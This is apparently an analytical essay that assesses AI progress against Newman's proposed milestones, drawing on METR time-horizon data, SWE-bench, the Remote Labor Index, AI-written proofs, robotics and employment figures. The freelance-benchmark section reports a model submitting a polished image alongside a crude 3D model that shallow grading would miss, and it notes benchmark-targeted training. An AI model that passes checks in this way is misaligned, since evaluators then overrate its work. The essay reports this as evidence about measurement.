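Progress has been faster than Newman assumed in his main estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At seven months per doubling, Newman's two hours would have grown to 27 only by about the end of 2027.

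| Starting horizon | Doublings to 200,000 hours | Months per doubling | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, late 2025 | 16 | 7 | start of 2035 |
| 2 hours, late 2025 | 16 | 4 | early 2030s |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 13 | 7 | mid-2034 |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 13 | 3.6 | late 2030 |

The first two rows are Newman's. The other two repeat his calculation with METR's new figures. They are not forecasts by Newman or METR, and they mix two task sets that may not be comparable. Applying his 50-fold correction for context and reliability to the last row moves the date from late 2030 to mid-2032.

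By the same calculation, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around September 2027. They would reach the length of the research projects the reader described in the second half of 2028, which is when the reader expected them to.

Newman was more dismissive of OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He called it "unambiguously inconsistent" with the trend and wrote that it would take a major breakthrough. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 590 hours by then, or three and a half months of one person's work. The goal no longer looks far off the trend, although a horizon of that length would still mean only an even chance of success on tidy tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company has reached its interim goal of an automated "research intern", which carries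 out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### How precise the horizons are

Kwa's January 2026 post listed the limitations of METR's method, and many of them match Newman's. He added that the figures are imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR had too few tasks longer than two hours, and it estimated the times for most of its longer tasks because nobody had timed a person doing them. If those estimates were consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Kwa also warned that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures are probably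 more complicated and take people longer to fix.

The shortage of long tasks became obvious with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

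The new task set has much longer tasks, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human completion times are estimates. The 27-hour figure is therefore much less reliable than the 50 minutes that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The growth rate is more certain. When METR (2026) moved to an enlarged task set in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. ErnestScribbler (2026) checked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. By Newman's calculation, an error of that size matters little because it equals 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. ErnestScribbler could not rule out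 that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the growth rate itself.

### Tasks with no answer key

The first half of Kwa's guess was right, since he predicted three to four months for well-defined tasks and the figure is 3.6. The second half, that realistic work would stay at seven months, is harder to check. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but METR has too few of these tasks to predict how fast the improvement will continue.

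In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

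Data from AI companies' own work point to a much larger gap than Newman allowed for. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), from November, covers how its researchers use AI, and Google has published some similar data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used both to estimate horizons on real work at an 80% success rate, and got about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's graph were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Newman's factor of ten for context would explain only part of that difference, and messiness may explain some of the rest. Naam also found that the gap was growing. If it is, no fixed correction like Newman's will be enough.

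Naam's comparison is rough, because he estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, but it is some of the most direct evidence so far that the graph overstates what AI can do in a real job. He also responds to critics who suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, or that some of the tasks in the data may be impossible.

### If AI speeds up its own progress

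Newman's calculation assumes that the doubling time stays the same. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, May 2026), he wrote that 2026 seemed to be the year AI was "starting to accelerate its own development". He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to benefit most, since their engineers can use the best coding agents before anyone else. He also thought a shortage of computing power might slow progress, though not stop it. The post gives no new date for automated software engineering.

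Others have moved their forecast dates much earlier. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On that basis, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

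Small changes of pace add up over 13 doublings. The estimate of late 2030 moves to early 2029 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and to 2034 if each takes 10% more. Kwa made a similar point about the model that Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, uses for its forecasts. Changing only the setting for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes can move the forecast date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

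## The real-world milestones Newman proposed, and what became of them

METR's graph tracks one of nine milestones that Newman set out in Second Thoughts in 2023. A milestone is an achievement specified in advance whose occurrence would show real progress in AI. Newman wanted milestones mainly as a filter, because AI companies announce something almost constantly and many of the announcements don't represent a real advance. He thought a good milestone should meet four criteria:

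- It is clearly defined and easy to evaluate.
- It indicates real impact on the economy and society.
- It tests the ability people care about directly, without a proxy such as the bar exam.
- It has no degenerate solutions, which satisfy the wording without the ability that the wording was supposed to require.

Newman's example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book that already met the milestone of the first published work of fiction by an AI. It contains 120 pages of stories, aphorisms and poems by Racter, a simple program with none of the abilities that an author normally needs. Newman doubts that anyone would have published the book if a person had written it. He sees the same risk in any milestone defined as an AI doing something "for the first time", since a fluke or a loose definition can satisfy it. Programs were already passing versions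 of the Turing test in the 1960s, mostly because the judges were unqualified.

Newman chose the nine milestones partly to test four abilities that he thought the language models of 2023 lacked: exploratory work, long-term memory, creative insight and robust reasoning.

| Milestone | What it was meant to reveal |
|---|---|
| Resolve issues in open-source software | Useful independent work that needs all four abilities |
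| Do jobs from online gig marketplaces | The same, over a wider range of skills |
| Make decisions with money at stake while talking to a customer | Resistance to manipulation, for example by a customer who claims to have cast a spell that compels a refund |
| Act as an executive assistant | Resistance to manipulation, and long-term memory |
| Complete a software project that takes a skilled programmer [x] hours | Planning and sustained work, with more memory and insight as x grows |
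| Produce new theorems, discoveries or engineering designs | Creative insight above all |
| Write a good novel | Exploration, memory and insight outside science and engineering |
| Do laundry in a random house | Physical work in a place nobody has prepared |
| Displace workers in a given job | Economic impact, one job at a time |

### Why AI spoils the measure

Open-source projects usually keep a public list of requested fixes and improvements, called issues. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, had 1,654 open issues when Newman wrote. They ranged from a typo in an error message to work that would take an expert years. Newman liked the idea of measuring what percentage of them an AI could resolve, because the work is real and scores would have plenty of room to rise.

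This measure has a problem he calls self-pollution. Suppose a project has 1,000 open issues and an AI can resolve 300 of them. Once people put it to work, those 300 disappear from the list and the AI scores 0% on the 700 that remain. A better AI that can resolve 200 of the 700 would score 29% at first, then 0% once it had resolved them. Newman concluded that the score would always be close to zero, however far AI had progressed. That slightly overstates the problem, since the initial score does show how much a new model improves on those already in use. But nobody could add up these initial scores to measure AI's overall ability, because each is a percentage of a different, harder list.

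David Glazer, who commented on drafts of the post, suggested measuring what share of closed issues AI had resolved without human help. This share can rise as AI improves, but it doesn't measure the ability of any particular new model. It is a noisy, delayed measure of the combined effect of all widely available tools, and it depends on how many people use them.

Another remedy is to freeze a set of issues and give every new model the same ones. Newman considered this but called it impractical, because a project's maintainers normally judge code changes and a snapshot can't include them. He also noted that people would fix some of the issues over time, and their solutions could end up in training data.

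Researchers at Princeton built SWE-bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of 2,294 real issues from public code repositories, and used automated tests instead of the maintainers to judge the fixes. According to Digital Applied (2026), the score on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-issue subset checked by people, became the industry's standard headline number. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on it, which leaves little room to tell the best models apart.

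So a frozen set was practical and useful for about two years. Newman was still right that tests are a poor substitute for review by maintainers, who would have rejected about half of the passing solutions METR showed them. Leaked answers seem to have mattered less, judging by Anthropic's filtered results.

### Freelance projects

Gig work becomes a skewed measure in the same way, because clients stop posting jobs that AI can do for them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) again deals with this by using a fixed set of projects. Epoch AI, in a piece also titled *Remote Labor Index*, describes the set as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on them, and the work was worth more than $140,000, so an average project took about 25 hours and cost nearly $600.

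An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
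| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The first five rows come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) matches the other two scores to their models. It also points out that the leading score has doubled roughly every three months, and that this can't continue for long because the score can't exceed 100%. From 41.3%, it can double only once more.

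Better models account for only part of the rise, because the Center for AI Safety also improved the setup they work in. Each agent now has a full desktop with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it. The budget is $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, well below the average price of the human work.

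The index also shows what happens when graders take shortcuts. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. This is a degenerate solution in Newman's sense, and a grader would catch it only by opening the 3D file. To save money, the Center built an AI judge, which it calibrated on older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while human graders gave them 6.25% and 8.33%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but anyone who relied on it would have thought automation was two or three times further along than it was.

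In its graph, METR assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The Center found no such pattern in the freelance projects, and if anything the models did slightly better on the longer ones. They could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. This removes the main support for extending METR's trend from software to remote work in general, at least for the models the Center tested.

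Even a score of 100% might not mean that AI had met Newman's gig-work milestone. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that it would not show full automation of these professions, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Someone has already found out what the client wants and written it down, which is often part of the job in the live market.

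The freelance market has also changed since the researchers froze their sample. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting, clients are combining skills in new ways, and AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. Glazer suggested in 2023 that the types, quantities and prices of jobs might reveal what AI was doing even if success rates could not. These signals are harder to interpret than a score, though. A larger budget may mean that people are doing the parts AI can't, or only that AI is in fashion.

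### From the Putnam to new theorems

Newman wrote that only two of his ideas, a top result in the Putnam competition and doing laundry, seemed to meet every criterion. The Putnam is an annual mathematics exam for North American undergraduates, with 12 problems worth 10 points each. It's an odd choice for someone who distrusts proxies, since it has no economic value and everything a candidate needs is on the page. He could defend it because it requires proofs, which are hard to fake, and because he allowed that a milestone might track a crucial ability without immediately affecting the world.

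AI has passed it. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90. The solutions had been public for most of a year by then, so the result is slightly weaker evidence than the same score on exam day would have been. It shows that a model can find and write out difficult proofs, but the exam doesn't test whether the model can choose a worthwhile problem or work for months on one that may have no solution.

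Newman expected success at the Putnam to come before new theorems, and it did. To count as a new theorem, a result had to meet a high standard of relevance and human-level difficulty, such as publication in a competitive journal. He excluded results that were interesting only because an AI had produced them, results from narrow systems like the protein-folding program AlphaFold, and flukes.

The proof that VP ≠ VNP easily clears the bar for difficulty. The question had been open since the late 1970s, and concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

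determinant = ad − bc, permanent = ad + bc.

The determinant and the permanent of an n × n grid are both sums of n! products, one for each way of choosing a single entry from every row and column. They differ only in that half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. Those signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in about n³ steps. For a 30 × 30 grid, that is 27,000 steps, while 30! is a 33-digit number. The new result proves that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Over ordinary numbers, any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than every fixed power of n.

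VP ≠ VNP is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, both with versions that a computer can check. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The proof is interesting even to people who don't know that an AI wrote it.

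Newman said that one success might be luck, but that several results in different fields would be strong evidence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had come out three days earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds solutions to two open problems in black hole physics and three working electronic devices the model designed from scratch. AI has met the milestone for theorems. The devices are a weaker case, because Newman wanted an engineering design that somebody uses in a commercial product.

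### Laundry in a stranger's house

For the physical milestone, a robot must consistently succeed at doing the laundry, cleaning up or cooking a meal in several real homes that are new to both it and its developers. It may have the help a house-sitter would get, such as a short talk with the owner about where things are. Newman specified a stranger's house because a developer can't tidy it beforehand to suit the robot.

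In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots using its π0.5 model to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The setting matches Newman's milestone, and the task nearly does, since tidying counts as cleaning up. But the robots sometimes failed, so the demonstration doesn't establish the consistency he asked for.

General-purpose models have since become much better at controlling robot arms in simulation. On RoboDojo Sim, Anthropic reports a score of 64.9% for Fable 5.2, and Hinchcliffe reports 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. But a simulation is the kind of artificial, controlled environment Newman wanted to avoid, and a failure rate of more than a third would be too high for a house-sitter. The scores suggest the milestone is getting closer, but they can't show that a robot has reached it.

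### Displaced workers

Newman's last milestone is met when AI visibly replaces people in a particular job. He gave the example of Google's level-3 engineers, the company's most junior. He expected regulation and general friction to delay the evidence. He also warned that some employers would replace people with AI before it was ready, and that job descriptions would shift to whatever AI still couldn't do.

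In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits the entry-level example, but they did not find widespread displacement.

The gap is large, but it doesn't meet Newman's milestone, which requires a named job that AI now does. Employers may hire fewer beginners because AI does what beginners used to do, because they expect it to soon, or for other reasons that happen to affect the same occupations. The figure would look similar in each case. It still measures something that matters in itself, and training a model on test questions can't inflate it.

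### What engineers choose to use

By 2025 Newman had moved away from using single achievements as milestones. He suggested replacing tidy tests with the questions of how fast and how broadly AI is improving on real problems. Neither question has a scoring rule, so the answers depend on what evidence one accepts.

In May 2026, in the second instalment of a Second Thoughts series on the state of AI, Newman relied heavily on what people choose to use to argue that Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He cited an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini for coding. He found it even more telling that engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to their own company's tools, and that several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch.

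Such choices have an advantage over a benchmark because an engineer who uses a tool all day sees the abandoned tasks and bloated code that a passing score doesn't show, and has good reason to switch if another tool is better. Self-pollution is also less of a problem, because people keep choosing between tools as their work changes.

But different groups choose differently. Newman conceded that the survey's audience might lean towards Anthropic. A larger survey by the Pragmatic Engineer in February 2026, reported by the newsletter amdatalakehouse, had a similar result, with 46% of 906 software engineers naming Claude Code as their favourite. The order is different among the general public. Sensor Tower's figures, as reported by AI Daily Pulse, give ChatGPT 46.4% of the world market for AI assistants, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Google can put Gemini in front of anyone who uses Search, Android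 or Gmail, and many people never compare it with anything else. Engineers are probably better judges of quality than the general public, but only for engineering work.

Newman used the same reasoning to estimate that Chinese models were about eight months behind American ones, longer than the usual estimate of three to six months. He argued that most comparisons use benchmark scores, and that Chinese models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. He added that Chinese models had not won a large share of the market, and that even Chinese companies often used American ones.

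In a footnote, Newman admitted that he wasn't sure why cheap Chinese models hadn't sold better. They might not be good enough in practice, but customers might also be biased against them or unaware of them. Because bias or lack of awareness could explain the low sales, market share is weak evidence that the models are worse than their benchmark scores suggest.

Later figures complicate his account of the market. CFi.CN's *GPT-6Astra发布 AI加速替代数字劳动力* (2026) cites a September research note reporting that Chinese models held eight of the top ten places by usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Developers there can switch easily and often care about price, so the ranking may reflect value for money more than ability. Usage also depends on access. When Newman wrote, Anthropic let outsiders use its best model, Mythos, only for cybersecurity, so a count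 of users would have badly underrated it.

### Borrowed judges and finished software

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) proposes a way to grade real work without relying on popularity. Classic benchmarks use short, text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts do better than AI. Epoch advises giving up at least one of those features. In one small test, its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked at which step each part first appears. The best models of the time scored about 40%.

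For work that is hard to grade, Epoch suggests entering AI in contests and reviews where people already judge each other. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. An AI might next try to win a best-paper award at a machine learning conference, publish a law review article or win a short-story competition.

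This would fix several of Newman's milestones. He struggled to say what makes a novel good, but literary juries decide that every year. If the jury doesn't know which entries are by AI, a book like Racter's can't win just because a computer wrote it. However, the method has a limit that Newman would recognise. A prize for a story or a paper rewards one finished piece, and doesn't show how many failed attempts came before it or whether the author would be a useful colleague.

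Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked instead at how much software reaches the public. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 times the coding for 1.3 times the releases).

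Hong and colleagues call the gap between scores and economic impact a "productivity paradox" and attribute it to the benchmarks, which favour easily graded tasks and which developers sometimes train their models to pass. The study of releases suggests that better benchmarks would close only part of the gap, because the extra code was written for real projects and most of the gain still never reached users. Somebody has to decide what to build, review it and persuade people to want it, and a model can be excellent at programming without speeding up any of that. Releases and downloads are therefore good measures of AI's effect on the software business, but they can understate what the models can do.
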